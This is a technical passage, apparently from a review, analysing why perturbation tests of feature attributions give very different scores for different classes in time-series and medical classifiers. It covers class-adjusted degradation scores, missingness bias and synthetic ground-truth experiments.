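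When the DS is near zero, the class probability may have stayed high in both removal orders, or it may have fallen equally fast in both. If the class probability for a recording falls from .95 to .10 along the same curve under LeRF and MoRF, the DS is 0 even though the network responded strongly. Telling these cases apart requires looking at both curves for each class, not only the difference between them.

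### The class-adjusted degradation score

Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for differences between classes. Let $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}$ be the mean over all recordings, $\mu_a$ the mean for class $a$, and $g$ the average of $|\mu_a - \mu_b|$ over all pairs of classes. Then

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha\,\frac{g}{2}$$

The tester chooses $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the penalty. Baer and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ throughout.

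With two equally large samples, this choice has a simple consequence. The overall mean is halfway between the class means, and half the gap is the distance from there to either of them, so

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \frac{\mu_0 + \mu_1}{2} - \frac{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}{2} = \min(\mu_0, \mu_1)$$

For example, class means of .50 and .10 have an average of .30 and a gap of .40. Subtracting half the gap from the average gives .10. The class-adjusted score is therefore the mean of the lower-scoring class, and the higher-scoring class does not affect it.

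This makes it possible to recover both class means from the published averages. The lower mean is the adjusted score, and the higher mean is twice the overall mean minus the adjusted score. The table lists both means for occlusion with zero replacement. Rounding in the published figures could shift the higher mean by up to about .002.

| Data set and network | Mean DS | Adjusted DS | Higher class mean | Lower class mean |
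|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | .130 | .005 | .255 | .005 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | .205 | -.001 | .411 | -.001 |
| FordB, ResNet | .058 | .010 | .106 | .010 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | .103 | .015 | .191 | .015 |
| Wafer, ResNet | .138 | .013 | .263 | .013 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | .278 | .016 | .540 | .016 |

In all six cases, one class has a mean of at most .016. On FordA, one class scores about .41 and the other about zero, so the average of .205 doesn't describe either class.

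The same calculation shows how much each class contributed to the comparison of methods in the FordB example with the local mean.

| Method | Mean DS | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | .102 | .014 | .190 |
| Integrated Gradients | .090 | .013 | .167 |
| Gradient SHAP | .081 | .014 | .148 |
| SmoothGrad | -.070 | -.006 | -.134 |
| Gradients | -.071 | .016 | -.158 |

The methods' scores differ by .348 on class 1 and only .022 on class 0, so class 1 almost entirely determines the overall ranking. Gradients rank last overall but first on class 0, by a margin too small to mean anything. The benchmark gives good reason to prefer occlusion to gradients for class 1 recordings, but almost none for class 0 recordings.

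Baer and colleagues also report that the replacements with the highest average scores often have the largest class differences. On the two-class data sets, this largely follows from how the two numbers are calculated. If one class stays at zero, the gap is exactly twice the average, so a higher average means a wider gap. For occlusion on FordA with InceptionTime, replacing values with zero, normal noise and uniform noise gives averages of .205, .141 and .019 and gaps of .412, .278 and .038. The more informative finding is that one class stayed near zero under all six replacements.

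### The effect of class sizes

When only one class responds, the average depends heavily on the proportion of each class in the sample. The class means of .540 and .016 on Wafer average .278 because Baer and colleagues sampled the classes equally. If another researcher tested the same attributions on the same network with the same replacement, but sampled the test set at random, the classes would have their natural shares of 11% and 89%.

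| Sample | Average DS |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers from both classes | .278 |
| Natural shares, if the rare class responds | .108 × .540 + .892 × .016 = .07 |
| Natural shares, if the common class responds | .892 × .540 + .108 × .016 = .48 |

The published averages don't show which class has the higher mean. An average of .07 would make occlusion look barely better than a random order, and .48 would make it look very good, even though the attributions and model outputs would be the same. Sampling the classes equally keeps the average from depending on class shares, but .278 still isn't a typical score for either class.

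In an imbalanced medical data set, the rare class is often the most important. A high average score could come entirely from healthy patients, so a hospital would learn very little from it about the explanations it needs for sick patients.

### What the penalty can hide

The adjusted score can change which method wins. On Wafer, again with InceptionTime and zero replacement, it puts Gradient SHAP ahead of occlusion.

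| Method | Mean DS | Adjusted DS | Higher class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | .278 | .016 | .540 |
| Integrated Gradients | .079 | .009 | .149 |
| Gradient SHAP | .050 | .036 | .064 |
| SmoothGrad | .044 | -.023 | .111 |
| Gradients | .024 | .012 | .036 |

Gradient SHAP ranks above occlusion on the adjusted score because its lower class mean is .020 higher (.036 compared with .016). The adjusted score ignores the higher class mean, which is .476 greater for occlusion. A user who needs reasonably consistent scores across classes may accept this, though .036 is hardly better than .016. The two methods may also have their lower means on different classes, which the adjusted score doesn't show.

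A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the effect. With two samples of equal size, the lower mean has a weight of $(1+\alpha)/2$ and the higher mean a weight of $(1-\alpha)/2$. At $\alpha = .5$, the weights are .75 and .25, and occlusion again scores much higher than the other method, .147 to .043. The ranking of the two methods reverses at an $\alpha$ of about .92. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the higher mean has a negative weight, so a method could lower its score by improving on the class where it already does best.

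The adjusted score also doesn't help much in choosing a replacement when one class never responds. For Integrated Gradients on FordA with InceptionTime, the adjusted score is .000 or .001 for all six named replacements, while the ordinary mean ranges from .016 to .173.

The penalty is weaker with more than two classes. At $\alpha = 1$ and with equal samples, the adjusted score is the average, over all pairs of classes, of the lower mean in each pair. With two classes, the penalty is at most 1, reached when the means are -1 and 1. With seven classes, it is largest when three means are -1 and four are 1. Twelve of the 21 pairs then differ by 2, so the average gap is 24/21 and the penalty is half of that, 4/7 or about .57.

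A single unresponsive class therefore lowers the adjusted score much less when there are seven classes than when there are two. If six classes have a mean of .40 and one has a mean of 0, the overall mean is .343 and the adjusted score is still .286. With two classes at .40 and 0, the adjusted score would be 0. Baer and colleagues caution that averaging over pairs may understate the class differences on ElectricDevices, where the adjusted scores fell less than on the Ford data sets.

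The average and the adjusted score are also not enough to recover the means of all seven classes. With InceptionTime on ElectricDevices, occlusion with the local mean has an average of .290 and an adjusted score of .229. These numbers would fit a moderate variation, with class means spread evenly from .15 to .43. They would fit equally well if six classes each had a mean of .35 and the seventh had a mean of -.08, in which case the attributions for that class would have failed the test.

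Even with two classes, the penalty measures the gap between them without identifying its cause. The attribution may be correct for both classes while the test responds to only one, or the test may work for both while the attribution is worse for one. Either case could produce means of .540 and .016, and therefore the same penalty. Baer and colleagues suspect learned biases in the classifiers. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) later used synthetic time series in which the relevant features are known.

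### Constants from -2 to 2

A different replacement might make the unresponsive class respond. The sweep over constants tests this, and the table shows the adjusted scores for Integrated Gradients with InceptionTime. For the three two-class data sets, each figure is the mean score of the lower-scoring class.

| Constant | FordA | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | -.077 | -.045 | -.116 | -.028 |
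| -1.5 | -.100 | -.060 | -.169 | -.010 |
| -1 | -.091 | -.063 | -.226 | .003 |
| -0.5 | .000 | -.016 | -.177 | .055 |
| 0 | .000 | .013 | .009 | .118 |
| 0.5 | .001 | .022 | .014 | .106 |
| 1 | .001 | .015 | .004 | .112 |
| 1.5 | .001 | .009 | .003 | .098 |
| 2 | .000 | .005 | .003 | .041 |

None of the nine constants gave both FordA classes a clearly positive score. On FordB, the best constant was 0.5, but the lower of the two class means was only .022. Moderate positive constants around 0.5 also worked best in the class-wise results for occlusion on FordB.

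Constants of -1 and below did more harm, giving one class in each two-class data set a clearly negative mean. On Wafer, raising the constant by half a standard deviation, from -0.5 to 0, increased the lower class mean from -0.177 to 0.009, even though the attributions were the same in both tests.

The pattern doesn't hold for every method. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP kept positive adjusted scores at every negative constant when applied to InceptionTime on ElectricDevices. The best constant also varied with the network and the method, so these results don't support recommending 0.5 in general.

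Replacing values with noise can have an even larger effect than replacing them with a constant. On Wafer with InceptionTime, occlusion had class means of .540 and .016 with zero replacement. With normal noise, the overall mean was -.204 and the adjusted score -.419, which gives class means of -.419 and .011. The class that scored .540 may have fallen to -.419, or it may have fallen to .011 while the other class fell from .016 to -.419. Either way, a tester who used only zero replacement would have drawn a very different conclusion about the attributions for at least one class than a tester who used only normal noise.

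The class gap also depends on the network, so it would be risky to estimate it on one network and use it to correct scores from another. When the perturbation value was changed from zero to the local mean, the higher of the class means for occlusion on Wafer rose from .263 to .620 with ResNet but fell from .540 to .088 with InceptionTime.

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that four data sets and two architectures are a narrow basis, and that the patterns may partly reflect their set-up. The basis is narrower still because FordA and FordB pose much the same problem and both networks are convolutional. The researchers also stopped removing data at half of each recording, to save computation and because the lower-ranked half usually contributes little. A class whose evidence is spread over most of the recording might respond only after more is removed. Large gaps between classes do exist in these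 experiments, but it remains unclear how common they are elsewhere.

### Images, texts and medical scans

Few image studies report scores by class. Tomsett and colleagues found that frog images stood out in both removal orders and also scored better than other classes on the correlation test. They left the causes to later work.

The evidence for texts is more detailed. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran removal tests on words that people had marked as evidence in six text collections. They measured comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the marked words are removed, with any rise counted as zero. The tests used no attribution method, so one can't have caused a difference between classes in these results, but people may have marked the evidence less completely for some classes.

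With RoBERTa, a transformer language model, comprehensiveness differed greatly between classes on several datasets. The difference was largest on a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators had marked personal attacks. They marked about 35% of the words in attacks but less than 5% in harmless comments, which usually contain nothing to mark. Removing the marked words from harmless comments therefore has almost no effect on the model's prediction.

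However, the length of the marked text can't explain every gap. Comprehensiveness also differed between classes on a set of film reviews, MultiRC (reading comprehension) and FEVER (fact-checking), although the marked passages were about equally long in both classes. On FEVER, removing the evidence usually had a larger effect when the model had predicted that the text refuted a claim than when it had predicted that the text supported it.

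Carton and colleagues then divided each drop in the output by the drop for a completely empty input, to account for how far the output could fall. Suppose a model gives "supports" a probability of .80 and "refutes" .20 when it receives no text. Removing all the text then lowers a "supports" prediction of .95 by .15 and a "refutes" prediction of .95 by .75. If removing only the evidence lowers them by .075 and .375, the raw scores differ by a factor of five, but both normalised scores are .50.

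This correction evened out the two classes on FEVER but not on the film reviews or MultiRC, where the marked words remained more comprehensive for the negative class. The model's output for an empty input can therefore explain the gap between the classes on some collections but not on others. The correction uses this output, which the class-adjusted score ignores and which a tester can measure without knowing anything about the attribution.

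Poolpol and colleagues calculated the area under the deletion curve separately for no-lesion, benign and malignant scans, but their tables give only the average of the three. The classes may not be comparable, because a scan without a lesion has no small region that an attribution should highlight, and the attribution maps for these scans varied more between methods.

Averaging over classes can hide a bias completely. Suppose the network outputs .80 for no lesion, .15 for benign and .05 for malignant on every masked scan. If the test records the probability of each scan's own class, the three class results will be close to .80, .15 and .05. Their average is one third, as it would be for any other fixed output, because the probabilities add up to 1. With black replacement, the averages for all the attribution methods and the random order were between .346 and .358. A network that gave nearly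 the same output for every masked scan would produce about the same averages, but they can't show what that output was.

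## Why one class responds to removal and another does not

Poor attributions are only one possible cause of a degradation score near zero for one class. The model may recognise that class by the absence of a pattern, which leaves the tester nothing to remove. It may also treat the replacement value as evidence for the class. Inputs of that class may start further from the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. Several of these causes can act together.

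### Recognising a class by an absence

Suppose a model searches a heart recording for one pattern, such as an irregular beat, and computes the probability of class 1, "abnormal", as

$$p(1) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s - 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-2)}}$$

where $s$ is the amount of the pattern present. Class 0, "normal", gets the remaining probability.

| Recording | Predicted class | Probability before removal | Probability with the pattern blanked |
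|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 5$ | 1 | .95 | .12 |
| $s = 0$ | 0 | .88 | .88 |

A correct attribution for the abnormal recording ranks the pattern first. The MoRF curve drops to .12 once the pattern is removed, while the LeRF curve stays at .95 until the test reaches the pattern, so the DS can be as high as .83. The normal recording has no pattern to blank, so every removal order leaves the probability at .88 and every attribution, even a perfect one, gets a DS of 0. With equal numbers of the two kinds of recording, the mean DS would be about .42 and the class-adjusted score would be 0.

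*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of reliance formally. A neuron encodes the absence of a pattern in a given input if adding the pattern lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron requires a negative weight from a detector for the pattern and a source of positive activation when the pattern is missing. In the example, the logit for "normal" is $2 - s$, so the constant 2 is that source.

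The positive activation can also come from the input. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Its "no green" score rose with the red and blue pixels and fell with green. Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels but did not show that green mattered. Blanking those pixels should lower the "no green" score, so a class that depends on an absence can still respond to removal. The attribution would then do well on the test even though it omits the effect of green.

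A second experiment used photographs of skin lesions. In the training images, every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. The table gives the network's accuracy on new images.

| Lesion | With patch | Without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.00 | .04 |
| Malignant | .00 | .99 |

Removing the patch ruins the predictions for benign lesions. Malignant images have no patch to remove, but adding one ruins their predictions too. This shows that a network can learn to recognise a class by the absence of a feature. Because the researchers planted this shortcut, the result doesn't show that networks often do so.

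One experiment on ordinary ImageNet networks added small patches to a corner of the images that most strongly activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier. In a VGG19 network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen to suppress the channel. In ResNet-50, the values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The suppressing patches lowered activation much more than the random ones, so these channels depend partly on certain patterns being absent. A class output combines many channels, so this result doesn't show that a whole class depends on an absence. That seems more likely when there are only two classes and one of them means "nothing found".

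### Replacement values that count as evidence

Suppose a different model uses only the average level $m$ of a recording, with $p(1) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(4m)$. Recordings with $m = .75$ and $m = -.75$ each get a probability of .95 for their own class. The table shows that probability after a constant replaces the whole recording.

| Replacement value | Class 1 recording | Class 0 recording |
|---|---|---|
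| -1 | .02 | .98 |
| 0 | .50 | .50 |
| 1 | .98 | .02 |

Here the tester decides which class responds. In the irregular-beat model, by contrast, every replacement that doesn't contain the pattern gives the same result.

Baer and colleagues suspect that an effect of this kind causes the class gaps they measured. If a classifier has learned to associate a certain value with one class, replacing the important features with that value may strengthen the prediction of that class, even when the attribution is correct.

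A tester can look for this by classifying an input made entirely of replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* reports such a test with eight replacements, in which ResNet50 assigned high confidence to some blank images. The paper argues that a neutral replacement should produce nearly equal logits for every class, which is sensible for ImageNet because its classes are about equally common. In the Wafer data, 90% of the training recordings belong to one class, so a model with no evidence could reasonably give that class a probability of about .90. A better standard for Wafer is that a neutral replacement should produce probabilities close to each class's share of the training data.

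A blank input tests only the end of the removal curve, and a half-masked input can contain misleading evidence of its own. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With a random half of the patches blacked out, a ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, among them maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original object. The same happened with other mask colours and other convolutional networks, and to a lesser extent with blurring.

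This systematic shift toward some classes is called missingness bias, and it can make an evaluation useless. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches according to four rankings: LIME's explanation of the ResNet-50, its explanation of the same architecture trained from another random start, its explanation of a vision transformer, and a random order. All four changed the ResNet-50's predictions about equally fast. With the vision transformer, they could leave patches out of the computation instead of painting over them. The ranking from the transformer's own explanations then changed its predictions clearly faster than the other three.

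They didn't report removal curves by class. Photographs of real crossword puzzles would probably keep their label through more removal than photographs of dogs, regardless of the attribution, but nobody has measured this.

### Measuring the bias

Sridhar and colleagues found a version of the problem in a vision transformer that classifies brain scans by tumour type or as healthy. In one scan, masking irrelevant regions changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. Predictions still shifted toward "healthy" when they did not mask the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

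They measure it by how much masking changes the frequency of each predicted class. Let $q_k$ be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $q'_k$ the share after random masking. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

$$D = \sum_k q'_k \ln \frac{q'_k}{q_k}$$

which is 0 if the shares stay the same. If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, then $D = .9 \ln(.9/.5) + .1 \ln(.1/.5) = .37$. Jain and colleagues had used the entropy of the predicted classes, a measure of how evenly they are spread. When the intact predictions are spread evenly, the two measures carry the same information, because $D$ is then the highest possible entropy minus the actual one.

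The divergence can miss a bias. If masking switched every "healthy" prediction to "tumour" and vice versa, the shares would stay at one half and $D$ would be 0. The divergence can also be high when the model responds sensibly, since "healthy" is a reasonable answer once a mask covers the whole tumour. Similarly, blanking each recording entirely makes the irregular-beat model label them all "normal", which gives a $D$ of .69 for equally common classes, even though the model uses only the beat.

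Missingness bias also affects AOPC and DS differently. If masking any region pushes a scan toward "healthy", the output falls for tumour scans and stays high for healthy scans, whatever the removal order. AOPC would then rate the attributions for tumour scans much better than those for healthy scans, even if they were random. DS would be close to zero for both classes because the removal order makes little difference to the output.

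### Correcting the outputs

The correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose, called MCal, works on the logits. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked input, the corrected logits are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where the matrix $W$ scales and mixes the logits and the vector $b$ shifts them. For four classes, this takes only 20 numbers. They fit $W$ and $b$ by minimising the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction for a masked input and the class the model predicted for the same input when intact. This fitting problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of the input masked.

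They tested the method on eight medical data sets:

- images: brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue, classified by a vision transformer;
- text: two collections of medical exam questions, answered by a Llama model;
- tables: intensive-care records, breast cancer measurements and fetal heart monitoring, classified by boosted decision trees.

On one image collection, the correction reduced the divergence from .170 to .009, while filling the gaps with the mean colour reduced it only to .097. On one tabular data set, the correction reduced it from .102 to .00002. Full retraining still did best on the brain scans. Accuracy on masked inputs improved in the three data sets for which the paper plots it, and accuracy on intact inputs didn't fall. LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected brain-scan model were also better at picking out regions that were enough to preserve its prediction.

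The comparison with retraining somewhat favors MCal, because MCal used a separate correction for each share masked, while a single retrained model covered all of them. When MCal used one correction for all shares, it usually did worse than retraining.

On the same image collection, leaving the masked patches out of the transformer's computation reduced the divergence only from .170 to .150, although this method had worked well on ImageNet. Part of the remaining divergence may be a reasonable shift in the model's predictions, since a model that never receives the diseased region has little basis for predicting disease.

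### Whether the corrected model is still the original

Sridhar and colleagues write that their method "fundamentally alters" the classifier. This can change a perturbation score. Suppose, for example, that masking half of any brain scan lowers the tumour logit by 4, and that the correction adds 4 back.

| Half of the scan masked | Tumour logit | Original probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
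| Tumour visible (LeRF) | -1 | .27 | .95 |
| Tumour hidden (MoRF) | -5 | .01 | .27 |
| Difference | 4 | .26 | .68 |

The contribution to DS rises from .26 to .68, although the attribution and the network's logits stay the same. The corrected score is evidence that the network still distinguishes the two masked scans internally, but only the original score measures how the classifier in use responds to them. A hospital that uses the uncorrected model should therefore report the original score and add the corrected one separately.

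In this example the correction only shifts a single logit, so it can't change which masked scan gets the higher probability. A full matrix $W$ can change this order because it mixes the logits of several classes. If each share has its own correction, each point on the perturbation curve comes from a slightly different model. Comparing LeRF with MoRF at the same share is still fair, but a drop from one share to the next may partly come from the change of correction.

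MCal's target is also questionable for perturbation tests. MCal learns to restore the original prediction even when a mask hides all the evidence, but a perturbation test works only if the output falls in those cases. No correction can help with the normal recording in the irregular-beat model. Its logit is the same after every removal, so its corrected logit at any given share is also the same, and DS stays at 0.

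### Confidence before removal

Two classes can lose the same amount of evidence and still get very different scores. Suppose class 1 inputs start with a logit of 6 in favour of their class and class 0 inputs with a logit of 2, and removing the top-ranked features lowers both by 3. The probability for class 1 falls from .998 to .953, while the probability for class 0 falls from .88 to .27, a drop almost 14 times as large.

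The arithmetic is certain, and Tomsett and colleagues' results for very confident predictions fit it. Edin and colleagues found that the highest and lowest possible AOPC varied a great deal between short reviews, even for a single model. But they didn't separate the reviews by class, and Baer and colleagues didn't publish the starting probabilities for each class, so we can only guess whether confidence explains much of the measured class gaps. Confidence can't explain a DS of exactly zero in logits, because equal losses of evidence would produce equal drops in logits.

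### Worse attributions for one class

An attribution method may also work less well for one class than for another. For example, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives no attribution to time steps whose value is zero, so it would miss the evidence for a class recognised by flat stretches at zero, but not for one recognised by spikes.

Baer and colleagues found in their study with synthetic series that agreement between attributions and the known feature locations also differed by class, which suggests that attribution quality itself can differ. But perturbation scores were usually better for the class with lower agreement, so better attributions can't explain those results. The researchers add that a model may legitimately use only part of a feature, such as its start, in which case low agreement isn't an attribution error.

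### Checks that separate the causes

The quickest check is to classify an input made up entirely of the replacement value, which takes one run of the model per value. Testing only one value can't show whether the model predicts a class because a feature is absent or because the replacement value favors that class. The irregular-beat model gives a blank recording a probability of .88 for "normal", and the average-level model gives a recording full of -1s a probability of .98 for class 0. Testing other values distinguishes the two cases, because the average-level model's prediction changes and the irregular-beat model's doesn't.

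Baer and colleagues recommend testing each input with several replacement values that push the model toward different classes. For every class, the tester would include at least one value for which the model assigns a blank input made of that value to another class. The resulting scores aren't directly comparable between classes, because each class gets a different test, but they show whether a class that seemed unresponsive can respond at all.

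If no replacement works, the tester can copy a stretch from a class 1 input into a class 0 input, with a random stretch as a control, much as Hesse and colleagues did with image patches. If the class 0 output drops sharply for the class 1 stretch but not for the control, this suggests that the model recognizes class 0 by the absence of class 1 features. The test still wouldn't give a usable score for the attribution. If an irregular beat counts as abnormal wherever it occurs, adding one has the same effect at every position, so no ranking of positions is better than another.

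Masking features in random order shows how much the output drops regardless of which features are masked. The comparison has to use each class's curves, because the DS of a random ranking always averages zero. If the output for tumour scans falls as fast in random order as in MoRF order, the fall is not evidence that the attribution identified the important features.

Edin and colleagues' search for the best and worst removal orders, designed for normalising AOPC, can serve as a further check. If the best and worst orders score the same on an input, no attribution could have scored better or worse, and the input should not count for or against any method. If the search finds a much better order than the attribution's, the attribution may be at fault. But the search may also have exploited an erratic response to masked inputs, so the better order should be retested with a different replacement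 to see whether it keeps its advantage.

| Cause | All-replacement input | Other replacement values | Random order within the low-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of a pattern | goes to the low-scoring class | no response unless they contain the pattern | output stays high |
| Replacement counts as evidence | goes to the low-scoring class | the class responds, or the gap reverses | output stays high or rises |
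| High starting confidence | no particular class | the gap remains, but shrinks in logits | small drop in probability, larger in logits |
| Worse attributions | no particular class | the gap remains | about as good as the attribution, while a search finds better orders |

These are the expected results when only one cause applies. The third column also assumes that the tester has found values that remove the evidence for both classes.

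In the published FordB results, class 0 scored close to zero under all six named replacements, which included noise, flipped signs and values inverted around the maximum. If biased replacement values were the only cause, all six would have to favour class 0. It seems more likely that the network defaults to class 0 when it finds no evidence for class 1. However, near-zero scores could also mean that the LeRF and MoRF curves fell together. The tests with constants from -2 to 2 on FordA and Wafer are also inconclusive, because the class-adjusted score shows only the lower of the two class means. If class 1 responded to one constant and class 0 to another, as in the average-level model, the adjusted score could be near zero for both constants. All four explanations are still conjectures for these real time series. Separate LeRF, MoRF and random curves for each class, together with the output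 for a blank recording, would rule out some of them with little extra work.

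## Agreement with known feature locations

Nobody knows where the evidence for a class lies in real recordings, so in June 2025 Baer and colleagues followed their work on real time series with a study of synthetic ones. They placed a single feature at a known position in each series, which let them compare how well an attribution located the feature with how well it did on the perturbation test.

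### Eight synthetic data sets

Each series has 150 time steps of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers added one of four shapes to a stretch of the series, called the feature window:

- a level shift, which raises the whole window by a constant $A$;
- a pulse, a smooth bump that reaches $A$ in the middle of the window;
- a sine wave of amplitude $A$ that repeats every ten steps;
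- a trend that climbs in a straight line from 0 to $A$.

Within a data set, both classes contain the same shape. In four data sets the classes differ in amplitude, with $A = 1$ for class 0 and $A = 2$ for class 1, and the window always has 60 steps. In the other four the classes differ in window length, with 30 steps for class 0 and 60 for class 1, and $A$ is always 2. The window's position is random, so a network cannot recognise a class by where the feature lies.

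The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each data set, using 1,000 series. They then explained the predictions for 300 test series with gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Fifteen of the 16 networks had a test accuracy of at least .90. The exception was InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, which had an accuracy of .723.

The perturbation test replaced time steps one by one with zeros or Gaussian noise, starting with either the most relevant step (MoRF) or the least relevant (LeRF). It stopped when the number of replaced steps equalled the length of the feature window.

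### Measuring the overlap with the feature

The ground-truth mask marks only the steps in the window as relevant. To compare an attribution with the mask, one picks a threshold and selects the steps that score above it. Precision is the share of selected steps that lie in the window, and recall is the share of the window's steps that are selected. If 24 of 40 selected steps lie in a 30-step window, precision is .60 and recall is .80. Lowering the threshold through all the attribution values traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is the AUC-PR.

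A random ranking gets an area roughly equal to the prevalence, which is the share of the series that the window covers. That is .20 for a 30-step window and .40 for a 60-step one, so raw areas are not comparable between the two. Baer and colleagues correct for this with

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \text{prevalence}}{1 - \text{prevalence}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0, and a worse-than-random one below 0. A raw area of .60 becomes .50 for the short window and .33 for the long one. Like DS, this location score uses only the order of the attributions, not their sizes, so a difference between the two scores cannot be due to one of them using sizes.

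### Opposite results for the two classes

The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, while DS was higher for class 0 in six of the eight. For sine waves of different amplitude and pulses of different length, the location score of class 1 was more than double that of class 0. Baer and colleagues conclude that attribution methods do perform differently on the two classes, and that DS and the location score measure different things.

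The averages in the appendix show a reversal on only five data sets, although the counts of seven and six suggest an almost complete one. For both kinds of level shift, the two scores favour the same class. For pulses of different length, both scores favour class 1.

The scores also agree poorly within each class. Their average rank correlation, calculated separately for each data set and class, ranges from -.18 to .291. For sine waves of different amplitude, it is -.18 for class 0 and .112 for class 1. A gap between the classes cannot cause these low values, because each correlation covers only one class. In this experiment, a researcher could therefore infer very little from an attribution's DS about how well it had located the feature.

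### Most of the reversal comes from ResNet

The published comparison of classes averages over both architectures. The table below shows each architecture separately for the six data sets with pulses, sine waves and trends. Its values are the appendix figures averaged over the three attribution methods and, for DS, also over both replacements. Each cell gives the value for class 0, then class 1.

| Shape and class difference | ResNet, location | ResNet, DS | InceptionTime, location | InceptionTime, DS |
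|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, amplitude | .19 / .29 | .54 / -.08 | .42 / .64 | .27 / .02 |
| Sine, amplitude | .23 / .43 | .50 / .07 | .20 / .63 | .37 / .43 |
| Trend, amplitude | .09 / .15 | .43 / -.04 | .34 / .49 | .14 / .41 |
| Pulse, length | .19 / .28 | .18 / .07 | .25 / .67 | .12 / .42 |
| Sine, length | .24 / .33 | .56 / -.01 | .35 / .50 | .26 / .34 |
| Trend, length | -.01 / .03 | .17 / -.08 | .22 / .29 | .16 / .14 |

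The two scores favour opposite classes on all six data sets with ResNet, but the same class on four of the six with InceptionTime. Of the other two, one is the data set on which InceptionTime was only 72% accurate, and the other has almost equal DS values.

The individual comparisons show the same split. Across three methods, two replacements and six data sets, class 0 had the higher DS in 32 of 36 comparisons with ResNet but in only 12 of 36 with InceptionTime. Class 0 still has the higher overall average on most data sets because the gaps are larger with ResNet. For sine waves of different length, class 0 leads by .57 with ResNet, while class 1 leads by .07 with InceptionTime.

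Baer and colleagues argue that the high accuracy of their networks rules out a classifier bias toward one class, but accuracy on intact series does not show how a network responds to altered ones. On the sine waves, ResNet's accuracy was .997 and InceptionTime's was 1.000, yet altering the same series gave opposite class gaps in the two networks. Retraining each architecture from other random starts would show whether the difference comes from the architecture or from these particular networks.

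### Why the ResNet results are surprising

In the amplitude data sets, class 0 is a weaker version of class 1. If replacing steps only weakened the feature, a damaged class 1 series should start to look like class 0, and a damaged class 0 series should still look like class 0. Class 1 should therefore have the higher DS.

For InceptionTime on trends of different amplitude, Integrated Gradients with zero replacement has a DS of -.011 for class 0 and .718 for class 1. The pattern reverses for ResNet on sine waves of different amplitude, where the same method and replacement give .778 for class 0, the weak waves, and -.067 for class 1. A DS of .778 is only possible if the average class probability under MoRF is at most .222. So ResNet mostly classified weak waves as strong ones while the test was replacing their top-ranked steps with zeros.

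The data preparation may be part of the reason. The researchers standardised the series before training, and their wording suggests they did so for each series separately. Standardising divides a series by its overall spread, which is larger when the sine wave is stronger. The noise outside the window therefore has a standard deviation of about .91 in class 0 and .75 in class 1. A network could learn to recognise class 1 by its quieter background, and zeros would make a class 0 background look quieter too.

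This would explain why zeros push class 0 series toward class 1 but leave class 1 series in class 1. It would also fit ResNet's lower location scores, because the mask marks the background as irrelevant. But the explanation is incomplete. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 should make the background look louder and so favour class 0. ResNet's class 0 scores on the sine waves were lower with noise than with zeros, but they were still well above its class 1 scores.

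Standardising also puts zero at the series mean, which is not the background level for every shape. The mean of a series with a 60-step level shift of height 2 is .8, so replacing values with the mean leaves 40% of the shift in place. For sine waves, the mean equals the background level.

The replacement can also change the sign of the DS. For pulses of different amplitude, all three methods had a negative DS on class 1 with InceptionTime when the replacement was noise (-.191, -.095 and -.122) and a positive one when it was zero (.124, .252 and .129).

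In the length data sets, the stopping rule also creates a difference between the classes, because the test replaces 30 steps in class 0 series and 60 in class 1 series. Suppose that under MoRF the output stays at .95 for the first 20 steps and then falls to .05, while under LeRF it stays at .95 throughout. For this same response, the DS is .30 if the test stops after 30 steps and .60 if it stops after 60. The rule would therefore raise scores for class 1, so it cannot explain why ResNet scores higher for class 0, but it may explain part of why InceptionTime scores higher for class 1.

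### Features the mask gets wrong

When a location score and a perturbation score disagree, the attribution may be wrong, the perturbation test may be wrong, or the mask may not match what the model uses.

A mask marks where the designers put the feature, but a network may use only part of it. Suppose a network recognises a level shift by the jumps at its two ends, and a correct attribution ranks six steps at those jumps first and the rest in random order. Its location score would be about .28 for a 30-step window and .19 for a 60-step one. The attribution is equally correct for both, so the difference between the classes comes from the mask. Baer and colleagues suspect that the attributions did concentrate on such jumps, and their location scores favour class 0 only when the classes have level shifts of different length.

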